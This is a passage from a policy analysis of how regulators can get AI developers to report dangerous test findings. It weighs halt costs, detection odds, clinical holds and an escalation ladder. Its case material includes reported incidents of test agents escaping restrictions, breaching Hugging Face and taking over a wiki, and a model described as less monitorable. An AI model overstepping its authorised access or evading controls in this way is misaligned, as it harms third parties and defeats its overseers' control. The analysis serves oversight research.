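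One cost of a halt is late revenue. Astra was unreleased on 7 August and launched on 3 September, so the finding delayed it by at most 27 days. Suppose the model earns $150 million a month more in profit than the older model would have. If its successor will replace it on a fixed date, the company loses 27 days of that extra profit, or about $135 million. If the successor also slips by 27 days, the company earns the same money 27 days later. The extra profit over an 18-month product life is $2.7 billion, so if capital costs 10 per cent a year, receiving it 27 days late costs about $20 million.

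Limits on sales can continue after the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, and it limited Astra in that market. OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If the limits cost $40 million a month in profit, their total cost would exceed the delay's $135 million in the fourth month.

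A developer pays for its computers whether or not it uses them. The loss from a halt is the daily cost of the paused computers, multiplied by the number of days and by the share that can't be switched to other work. If the paused computers cost $10 million a day and half of them can be switched, a 14-day halt costs $70 million. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs, evaluations and product work, so it could probably reassign some of its machines.

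The monitoring that came with the pause may cost more than the pause. A 20 per cent overhead for 70 days costs as much as leaving the same computers idle for 14 days, whatever their price. If the monitoring covers fewer machines than the pause did, it takes longer to cost as much.

Lost ground is the hardest item to estimate. One approach is to ask how much the delay raises the chance that a rival gets there first, and multiply that by the value of being first. A rise of 15 percentage points on a prize worth $1 billion comes to $150 million. (The prize should leave out sales already counted as late revenue.)

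This figure depends on what rivals do in the same weeks, which the developer may not know. In mid-August, Anthropic said it needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its training environments after incidents of its own. OpenAI had therefore lost less ground than it appeared to in August. Shared limits of the kind OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would reduce this guesswork.

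An analyst can try to estimate what a pause costs a publicly traded company by comparing its share price with the wider market on the day it announces the pause. This was not yet possible for OpenAI or Anthropic in August, when both were still preparing to list their shares. Even for a listed company, the price change would reflect two pieces of news, because investors would learn both that work on a dangerous model had stopped and that the model was very capable.

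A pause can help a developer keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without one. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. If the pause kept ten researchers who would each have cost $10 million to replace, it saved $100 million.

These assumptions give a wide range for a case like Astra's.

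| Item | Low estimate | High estimate | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch delayed by 27 days | $20 million | $135 million | Whether the successor slips too |
| Computers paused for 14 days | $70 million | $140 million | How many find other work |
| Six months of monitoring | $0 | $360 million | Whether the developer would have added it anyway |
| Six months of limited access | $0 | $240 million | Whether customers buy something else from the company |
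| Ground lost to rivals | $0 | $150 million | Whether rivals pause too |
| Researchers who stay | −$100 million | $0 | Whether they would otherwise have left |
| Total | −$10 million | $1,025 million | |

The reporting limit of $0.71 billion, calculated earlier for a detection probability of 0.3, falls inside this range, so an authority with estimates this rough couldn't tell whether the developer would report. In the high estimate, the two-week pause accounts for $140 million, while monitoring and limited access account for $600 million. The conditions for resuming work may therefore matter more than the length of the pause to a developer deciding whether to report.

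An open-ended pause also has a higher expected cost than its most likely length suggests. If a developer sees an 80 per cent chance that a stop will last two weeks and a 20 per cent chance that it will last six months, the expected length is about 47 days. OpenAI could accept an open-ended pause in September partly because it would decide for itself when to resume.

An authority will have to get many of these numbers from the developer, which has a reason to exaggerate them if it wants a lighter rule. Some are easy to check, because cloud companies publish rental prices for similar computers, and the intervals between a developer's earlier launches show roughly when the next one was due. Total revenue is a poor guide to the cost of a halt. OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in the autumn, but there is no evidence that the pauses caused this. Astra was on sale from 3 September, and the company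 said in August that work on customer products was continuing.

### How often outsiders find out

To measure the detection probability, an authority would have to divide the number of hidden findings that came out by the total that existed. Nobody outside the developers knows that total. Casar's office asked OpenAI how often in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. Without an answer, outsiders can count only the hidden findings that came out, which makes the detection rate look like 100 per cent.

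Comparing overlapping searches can partly solve this problem. Suppose one team finds eight websites that agents have misused and another finds six, with four on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites, so it probably found about half of all the sites, which would put the total at about 12. Together the teams found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations and counted more than ten previously undisclosed websites, so anyone with the investigators' separate lists could try the calculation. The estimate would be too low if the investigators had all searched the same archives, because they would tend to miss the same sites.

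Such a search covers only activity that leaves traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face spotted intruders on its own servers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the wiki researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Cable and colleagues used records from a web security service and a Portuguese web archive. None of these people could have found a test score stored inside a company. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Astra's score, an employee, an outside tester or the government's voluntary review of new models could have revealed it, but a developer can decline that review.

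An authority therefore needs separate detection probabilities for incidents and for test results. If hidden incidents are discovered 80 per cent of the time and hidden test results 10 per cent, the earlier concealment penalty of $1 billion and accident loss of $0.2 billion give a reporting limit of $5 billion for an incident but only $0.33 billion for a test result. A developer facing a halt that costs $0.7 billion would report an incident but hide a test result. In the 2026 record, outsiders exposed several incidents but no test results, which fits a gap of this kind but can't show how large it is.

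Discovery can also come too late to be useful. Cable and colleagues date the end of the wiki activity to 22 June. The public learned of it 74 days later, a day after Astra went on sale, which was too late to delay the launch if the incident should have done so.

A company can stay silent in public and still report to an authority. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have told the Commission before the news broke, or only once the incident was public. When estimating how often developers report without pressure, this timing matters more than the fact that OpenAI reported.

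In other cases the company itself didn't know. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI learned only much later what its agents had done on government websites. A penalty for concealment can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. It would also have done little about the June alarm, which staff saw but misjudged. Better monitoring addresses both problems and makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know.

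### Whether developers stop without being made to

The Astra disclosure is the best evidence that developers will report dangerous findings and stop without a legal duty. OpenAI published an alarming result within a day, even though nobody outside the company is known to have had it. The enforced delay to GPT-5.6 had given OpenAI reason to expect trouble over a stronger model. It then withheld some of Astra's most marketable abilities from most customers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. In the weeks after the July breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

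The rest of OpenAI's record supports a narrower conclusion, that the company disclosed and stopped when outsiders were already investigating or when it could choose the scope and end date itself. Outsiders had published first in both July and September. OpenAI learned of the wiki incident before outsiders exposed it, and said nothing publicly. After the July breach, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

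Restrictions alone don't easily explain the wiki case. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and no automatic restriction would have followed if it had. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI's explanation is that it treated the episode as misalignment (behaviour its developers didn't intend), similar to cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such things. That may be sincere, but fear of more bad publicity just before a major launch could also have kept the company quiet. If so, reporting can hurt a developer even when it triggers no restriction.

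Astra fits the narrower conclusion too, because OpenAI controlled the restriction. It decided which work to stop, judged its own safeguards and picked the launch date. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the slowdown was also partly meant to improve monitoring, and according to Senator Blumenthal's office, OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was "less monitorable". An outside authority might have accepted the refusal rate and still delayed the launch.

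OpenAI may have had less admirable motives as well. Calling a model dangerous advertises how powerful it is, and the company had introduced Astra only five days earlier by publishing the model's solutions to ten open mathematical problems (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities*, 2026). Publicity could explain the announcement, but not why OpenAI withheld features that customers wanted to buy. OpenAI could also have been short of computing capacity and lost little by postponing a large run. Monitoring that uses up more capacity makes this less likely, but only a log of what the computers did during the pause could rule it out.

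A TechSpot article raised the possibility that a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown. The post it cites is dated 10 August, after OpenAI had announced the Astra finding and the July pause had begun, so the post could have affected only later decisions.

A developer that designs its own restriction can keep the cost below its reporting limit. If OpenAI weighed costs this way, the Astra disclosure means that its limit was at least the cost it expected from a slowdown it controlled. OpenAI might have reported the same result if an official could have kept the model off the market for six months, but its actions between July and November don't show whether it would have.

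## Choosing a first response developers will accept

An authority has to act on a threshold finding before it knows how serious the finding is. Its first response should bring in information early and delay any harm while officials and the developer learn more. The response should also not make the developer regret reporting, because the developer will soon test another model and its rivals will have seen how the authority treated it.

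### What mild responses can stop

Five responses are mild enough to come first. One of them, early government access, lets officials test the model themselves before its release.

| First response | Main cost to the developer | Danger it can reduce | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | Staff time, and legal or press trouble if the notice leaks | Attacks that others can prepare for once warned | Anything the model does in the meantime |
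| Early government access | Staff time and tighter security around the model | Mistakes in the developer's own tests | A release that goes ahead as planned |
| Notice period | Sales during the wait | Attacks that defenders can block within the period | Theft, accidents in internal use, and anything slower to fix |
| Added safeguards | Engineering, computing power and some customers | Misuse by ordinary customers | Theft, and internal use without the safeguards |
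| Limited release | Sales to everyone without approval | Misuse by the general public | Theft, internal use, and misuse by approved customers |

The best first response depends on the kind of danger. If a model can find flaws in software, a few weeks' warning gives the software's makers time to fix many of them, and they can use the model to do it. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a few weeks' warning is of very little use, because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. A notice period therefore suits findings about hacking, while findings about weapons call for safeguards or a limited release from the start.

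Even a confidential notice can harm a developer, beyond the staff time it takes. The worries Kolt and colleagues list are lost trade secrets, a damaged reputation, legal liability, and rivals who don't take the same risk. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. The suit concerns the breach itself, but developers can see that facts they send to an agency might later help a plaintiff.

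Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect a company from liability for taking part in the reporting scheme. This protection should not extend to liability for harm from an accident, because that would reduce the developer's expected accident loss and so lower the reporting limit.

### Mythos and the 30-day review

Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos in April 2026, though no authority had ordered it to. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave up most of the market but still chose its customers, offering Mythos to a handful of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

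The White House then wrote its own response. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, Tom's Hardware reports. President Trump shelved a draft on 21 May, reportedly because he worried it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. That draft asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days, makes participation voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing.

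The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models cross the classified threshold. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners" (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), so officials see it earlier than they would if the period ended at the public launch.

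The earlier invented figures give a rough idea of what the cut from 90 days to 30 achieved. A delayed launch costs the developer $5 million a day, its own expected accident loss is $200 million, and the authority has a 10 per cent chance of hearing about a hidden test result. The order has no penalty for silence, so the reporting limit is $200 million / 0.9, or $222 million. The testing limit is still $111 million.

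| Wait | Cost if the launch slips by the whole wait | Would the developer report a result it has? | Would it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $70 million | Yes | Yes |
| 30 days | $150 million | Yes | No |
| 90 days | $450 million | No | No |

Part of the wait may cost nothing, because a developer needs some time to prepare a finished model for launch anyway. If that preparation takes three weeks, a 30-day review delays the launch by nine days and costs $45 million, which is within both limits. A 90-day review costs $345 million and exceeds both.

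The shorter review also gives less protection. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they fix 50 per cent during a 30-day wait and 88 per cent during a 90-day one. If 95 per cent of developers accept the short review, the long one protects more people only when at least about 55 per cent would accept it. Shortening the wait was therefore the better choice only if the longer one would have driven away nearly half of the developers.

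### Participation so far

The largest American developers appear to be taking part. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to government testing in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days of the order, OpenAI promised to comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). In September, Sam Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra before its release. He called the process productive and said "we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra launched 28 days after OpenAI's finding, so a review that began after the finding must have taken less than 30 days.

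Outsiders can't tell who declined, and the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public won't even learn which companies the government invited. In mid-October, when the White House had still not published the framework that implements the order, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers. A company outside the process also can't know where the classified threshold lies, so it may have to ask the government whether its result matters.

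Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents. The framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and not open ones, which anyone can download. During the review, employees have limited access to the model, and logs record who uses it. Axios doesn't specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's. If they are the developer's, the review also limits the developer's internal use of the model. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That keeps the delay short, but the government sees a model only after the developer has been running it for some time.

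Participation also depends on how much a company needs the government's favour. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that China doesn't care about that. High participation among a few American companies is therefore weak evidence of how other developers would respond to the same offer.

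### Whether the order can stop a dangerous release

The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. A developer could let the government test its model, learn that it is dangerous and still release it on schedule. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball, but it has no enforcement mechanism either.

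In practice, officials restricted models by other means. The June export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two models, and the company disputed the order but obeyed it (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.6 launched to only about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. By mid-July the administration was deciding who could use new models, two people told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), but a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

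Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. This criticism and the complaint that the order is too weak can both be right, because the order itself can't stop a release but export controls and informal pressure can, at least when the developer is American and has a lot to lose.

The possibility of informal pressure raises a developer's expected cost of sharing a worrying result. Suppose the developer sees a one-in-five chance of four months of limited release, which would cost $600 million, and otherwise expects the $45 million review. Its expected cost is then $156 million. That is below the reporting limit of $222 million but above the testing limit of $111 million, so the developer would report a worrying result it already had but would prefer not to run a test that could produce one.

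Developers and their lawyers seem to think this way. OpenAI complied with the restrictions on GPT-5.6 but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, because the firm expects congressional oversight and enforcement to increase.

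### Light duties for many events, heavy duties for few

The federal review starts when a model is nearly ready for release, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. State laws look more promising because they require developers to report "critical safety incidents" whether or not a release is near. California, New York and Illinois define the term identically.

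Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against that definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

All of those conditions have to hold at once. OpenAI's agents did break out of their restrictions, but they may have used every means available to complete the task without hiding anything from OpenAI. The test was meant to measure hacking on set problems, so it probably doesn't count as one designed to provoke the deception. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably didn't require OpenAI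 to report the breach. They also point out that the definition is circular, because officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or raised the risk, and the report is supposed to supply those details.

Arnold and Llerena propose that the law require reports on a wide class of events when reporting takes little effort, and use the narrow definitions in today's laws for more onerous disclosures. The wide class would cover any event likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. They suggest including information that is unexpected, indicates advanced ability in a field such as hacking or biology, or shows a failure of safety or security.

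OpenAI's record in 2026 is a useful test of the difference. The judgements in this table apply the two definitions to public information, and a lawyer with the full facts might disagree with some of them.

| Event | Is it a critical safety incident under state law? | Would it need a light report? |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents reach the internet without permission, noticed in May | Probably not, without harm or clear deception | Yes, as a security failure |
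| Hugging Face breach, July | Doubtful | Yes, on all three grounds |
| Astra's possible "critical" hacking ability, August | No, because a test score harms and deceives nobody | Yes, as a sign of advanced ability |
| Agents take over a German wiki | Doubtful, because catastrophic risk is hard to show | Yes, as unexpected behaviour |

A light report in May would have reached officials weeks before the breach, and one of them might have asked how secure the test environment was. But even then, people might not have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff saw an alarm in June and decided to carry on.

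Arnold and Llerena apply their rule to disclosure, but it works for restrictions too. A developer loses little by sending a short confidential note about something odd. If each odd event triggered a month's delay, the developer would have a strong incentive to argue that the event wasn't odd.

Existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, which can be too little to be useful. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with the emergency work, then a thorough account once the event is over or when officials ask for it. For the Hugging Face breach, that account would cover how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and what safeguards it would add before restarting. Officials would need investigative powers to get information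 that a company left out.

A wide definition also brings in many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to adjust the definition, so that developers can stop reporting a type of event once everyone understands it. The reports must also reach someone who can act on them. Some state laws limit what agencies can pass on from assessments of internal use, even though the federal government would handle most threats to national security.

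### Getting developers to test

A duty to report, whether light or heavy, does not stop developers from avoiding testing, a risk that Kolt and colleagues raised in 2024. To address it, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the tests.

A useful minimum standard for testing would specify the number of attempts as well as what to test. In the earlier example, where an attack succeeds once in 20 tries, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the attack succeeds once in 100 tries, the tester needs 299. The standard should also require good tools and testing with filters switched off. Even a careful list of tests covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and it goes out of date as models gain abilities. A regulator that relied on the list alone would have to revise it often and repeat some of the tests itself.

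Reports on a fixed schedule also make it harder to stay silent, because a missing report is obvious and a routine one attracts little attention. But a schedule adds delay. If developers report every 91 days and findings arrive at random times, the chance that a report falls due within 28 days, the time between Astra's finding and its launch, is about 31 per cent. Otherwise, the model would be on sale before the authority read about the finding. Quarterly reports can therefore cover ordinary results and near misses, but developers need to report a possible threshold finding within days.

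Pooled or anonymous reports reduce the harm to a company's reputation. Arnold and Llerena would let developers anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for having uncovered a problem. This works for questions such as how often test agents reach the internet without permission. It works badly for a threshold finding, because an authority can't question an unknown company about its model or restrict that model. Anonymity also protects developers less when only a handful of companies build such models. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it describes. They recommend removing names from the versions sent to other developers and outside experts, while letting trusted government bodies see the names.

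Many of these designs had already been proposed by 2024. Kolt and colleagues suggested that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others, which would give companies a reason to join and stop rivals from benefiting without contributing. They also suggested that each developer pay a bond in advance and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. Another proposal from that year was a government clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities. It would pass each serious report to the agency best able to prepare a defence, much as security researchers warn a software maker before publishing a flaw.

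Governments have adopted parts of this. Developers in California now send the state confidential summaries and incident reports, and the June order set up early government access. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearing house to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but this doesn't replace a central office for reports about what models can do. Latham & Watkins note that the order doesn't settle whether the public could demand the information companies submit, or whether the government could use it against them in court. The state laws include neither the bond nor the rule that only contributors receive information.

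### When a mild response comes too late

A mild first response only makes sense if the harm won't occur before officials have studied the report. If they need two weeks and the harm could come in three days, responding with only a notice leaves 11 days in which the harm could occur while the authority knows of the danger and does nothing about it.

The clearest case is a model already acting outside its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The developer has to stop the model, cut its internet access and warn whoever it has reached, all within hours. A strict response can still be cheap if it is short and narrow. By the earlier figures, a three-day stop costs $30 million, half from delayed sales and half from idle computers, which is well below even the testing limit of $111 million.

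A developer can't recall the copies of an open model that people have downloaded, and restricting the developer after release wouldn't affect those copies. An authority that suspects such a model is dangerous should therefore block its release until the tests are finished. The federal framework instead excludes open models from review. This may spare smaller developers and researchers some cost, but it leaves out the releases for which early access matters most.

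The hardest case is a test result suggesting that a model can help someone cause mass deaths with a pathogen. One misuse could be irreversible, and a three-day stop achieves little because the model will be just as capable afterwards. The authority needs strong safeguards in place before anyone outside the company uses the model, however long they take to build. That may cost the developer more than it would accept and still report the result. Hidden test results also seldom come out, so the developer has a motive and an opportunity to keep quiet. This is the strongest reason to require the same safeguards of every large model, whatever its score.

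## Moving from safeguards to a halt in steps

Safeguards sometimes fail, so an authority needs stronger restrictions ready. An escalation ladder is a set of increasingly severe restrictions, with rules for moving a case up or down as evidence arrives. Its main source is the enforcement pyramid that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in 1992, drawing on studies of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies.

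In one of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples, a regulator first tries persuasion. If the company still doesn't comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Most cases end at persuasion, which gives the pyramid its wide base. They argued that persuasion works better when the regulator has a severe sanction in reserve, even one it rarely uses.

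The regulator needs the middle steps because the threat of a severe sanction alone isn't believable. If a broadcasting regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, it can't punish ordinary offences, because the public would find the sanction excessive. The stations know this. Middle steps also discourage stalling, because a company that drags out negotiations faces heavier penalties and more inspections.

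Under an enforcement pyramid, a company can avoid severe sanctions by cooperating. This only partly fits dangerous findings, because an AI developer can report promptly, answer every question and still face a halt if its model is dangerous. The threat of a halt then discourages reporting. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) mentions other approaches to enforcement, such as responding to an organisation's reasons for breaking a rule and regulating according to risk. Regulators can combine these approaches for AI by choosing the step, from safeguards to a halt, according to how dangerous the model is, and setting fines according to the developer's conduct.

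### A ladder for AI findings

A ladder for AI could have five steps. The first table lists the evidence that triggers each step, what the developer must do, and who decides.

| Step | Entry evidence | Measure | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | An unexpected result or a security failure | Send a short confidential notice within three days | The developer |
| 2. Review | A required test reaches a threshold or can't rule it out | Give officials access and delay release | The authority's head of testing |
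| 3. Safeguards | A second team confirms the ability | Add filters, monitoring or tighter security before release | A panel of officials and outside experts |
| 4. Partial halt | The safeguards fail a test, or the model gets around its controls | Stop the activities that create the danger, such as running agents with internet access | The same panel |
| 5. Full halt | The model could cause mass deaths and no safeguard passes | Stop training, internal use and release | The head of the authority, on the panel's advice |

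The second table covers how each step ends. The time limits are proposals that nobody has tried on AI developers.

| Step | Time limit | Appeal | Condition for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | 14 days | None, because nothing has to stop | The authority finds no reason for a review |
| 2. Review | 30 days | Written objection, with an answer in five days | Officials repeat the test and rule out the threshold |
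| 3. Safeguards | Officials test them within 21 days of delivery | Independent technical panel | The safeguards pass, and release goes ahead with them in place |
| 4. Partial halt | 30 days, renewable with new written reasons | Tribunal hearing within 14 days | The developer fixes the named fault and officials confirm it |
| 5. Full halt | 60 days, renewable in the same way | Tribunal hearing within 14 days, while the halt continues | Some activities become safe to resume, and the case drops to a partial halt |

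A case should be able to start at any step if the evidence is strong enough. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a partial halt would have been right from the first hour, so one senior official should be able to order a stop of up to three days while the panel meets. The Astra finding in August would have started at a lower step. OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability, which is enough for a review, and the stricter security it then required belongs to the safeguards step.

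The rules also have to cover what happens when the authority misses a deadline. In the first two steps, the developer should be free to carry on, so that delays can't turn a review into an unofficial ban. If the authority misses a deadline during a halt, the halt should stay in force and the case should go to the tribunal, which can renew or lift it.

The original order should state the conditions for moving down to a less strict step. A developer can work out what to build and roughly how long the halt will last from a condition like "an outside team fails to break out of the test environment in ten days", but not from "improve security". In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of a six-month stop raised the expected length of a two-week pause to 47 days. Clear conditions can therefore make a halt less burdensome without weakening it.

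### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU has something close to a ladder for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable systems behind products such as chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", the persuasion at the base of the pyramid, and uses formal powers if those dialogues are not enough.

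*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three formal powers designed to escalate in sequence. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it run its own tests on a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission request changes, up to withdrawing or recalling the model.

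A test can also start without a report from the developer. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets an independent scientific panel send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of what they do.

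Article 93 sets a clearer standard of evidence for its middle step than for its top one. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern". To request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, the request need only be "necessary and appropriate", and the article sets no time limit. These restrictions also concern the market and don't obviously cover training or internal use, so they might not have stopped the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

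A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, that is up to €900 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a reply. Companies can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU's Court of Justice, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

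A developer can move back down the steps by negotiating a commitment to reduce the risk. The Commission can make the commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The implementing regulation lets it reopen proceedings if the developer breaks the commitment, if the information behind the decision was incomplete or misleading, or if the risk changes significantly. A developer that hides its worst result to get a quick settlement could therefore lose the settlement. The Commission also has five years to impose a fine, and its requests for information restart that period. If a hidden breach has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, it has a 41 per cent chance of being discovered within five years.

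In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. But it needs evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it might not be able to use this power when a developer has followed every rule and then reports an alarming result.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a spokesman for the European Commission said it could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's agent incidents after judging their voluntary disclosures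 insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. No restriction under Article 93 had become public by early December.

Staffing may limit which steps the AI Office can take. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030. If developers think the office can't carry out a full evaluation, they have little reason to fear the stricter steps that follow it.

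### Clinical holds in drug trials

American drug regulators have much more experience stopping work in progress. A company or university that wants to try a new drug on people (the sponsor) must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to decide whether the trial is safe to start. The agency can block the trial with a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed study or suspend an ongoing one. A hold can cover some or all of a drug's studies.

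During the trial, federal rules require the sponsor to report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after deciding that a reaction qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days after first hearing of it. Sponsors therefore have the least time to argue internally about the worst cases, which would be a good rule for AI findings too.

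A hold on an ongoing study prevents the sponsor from recruiting new patients, according to the FDA's *SOPP 8201*. Patients already taking the drug may continue if the FDA thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, as NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) explains. An AI authority could similarly stop new customers from getting a model while letting hospitals that already depend on it keep using it.

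To end a hold, the sponsor answers every concern the FDA has raised. The FDA has committed to reply within 30 days of receiving a complete answer, so the hold can last much longer than 30 days. In December 2021 the FDA put a partial hold on bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease and lifted it a year later, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. If rivals could overtake an AI model in a few months, a year-long hold might harm its developer as much as a ban.

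Clinical holds are common. The Wall Street Journal counted 747 in 2022, up from an average of 664 a year in 2017–21 and 557 in 2011–16, according to Awesome Capital (2024). Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66 per cent and trial applications by 43 per cent, so the number of holds per application rose by about 16 per cent. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* gives lower figures for 2022, with 380 holds at the FDA's drug centre and 70 for gene and cell therapies. The counts probably differ because they cover different offices and types of application.

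The share of applications for biological products that the FDA put on hold fell from 26 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 22 per cent and then lower, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. An FDA official partly credited a programme that lets sponsors meet the agency before starting clinical studies. Many of the problems that lead to holds can be fixed. Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues studied the manufacturing and quality problems behind holds on 147 commercial and 211 research applications.

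Drug companies keep applying even though they know a hold is quite likely. That doesn't show that AI developers would keep reporting under similar odds. The law requires a drug company to go through the process to run the trials it needs to sell a drug, and the outside doctors who run those trials see the patients who fall ill. An AI developer can sell a model without permission, and its worst test result may exist only on its own computers.

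The FDA can also hold a clinical trial because it needs more safety data, so a sponsor gains nothing by looking less carefully. This feature would be easier to copy. An AI authority with the same power could start a review when a required test is missing or too weak, as well as when the score is alarming, so developers could no longer avoid the escalating restrictions by not testing.

### Developers count the later steps

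Even if the first step is mild, reporting can be expensive for a developer that expects stricter steps to follow. Suppose the first step costs $0.1 billion and a halt costs another $2.0 billion. The expected cost of reporting is then $0.1 billion plus $2.0 billion times the chance of a halt. As before, the reporting limit is $0.71 billion at a detection probability of 0.3 and $2.0 billion at 0.6.

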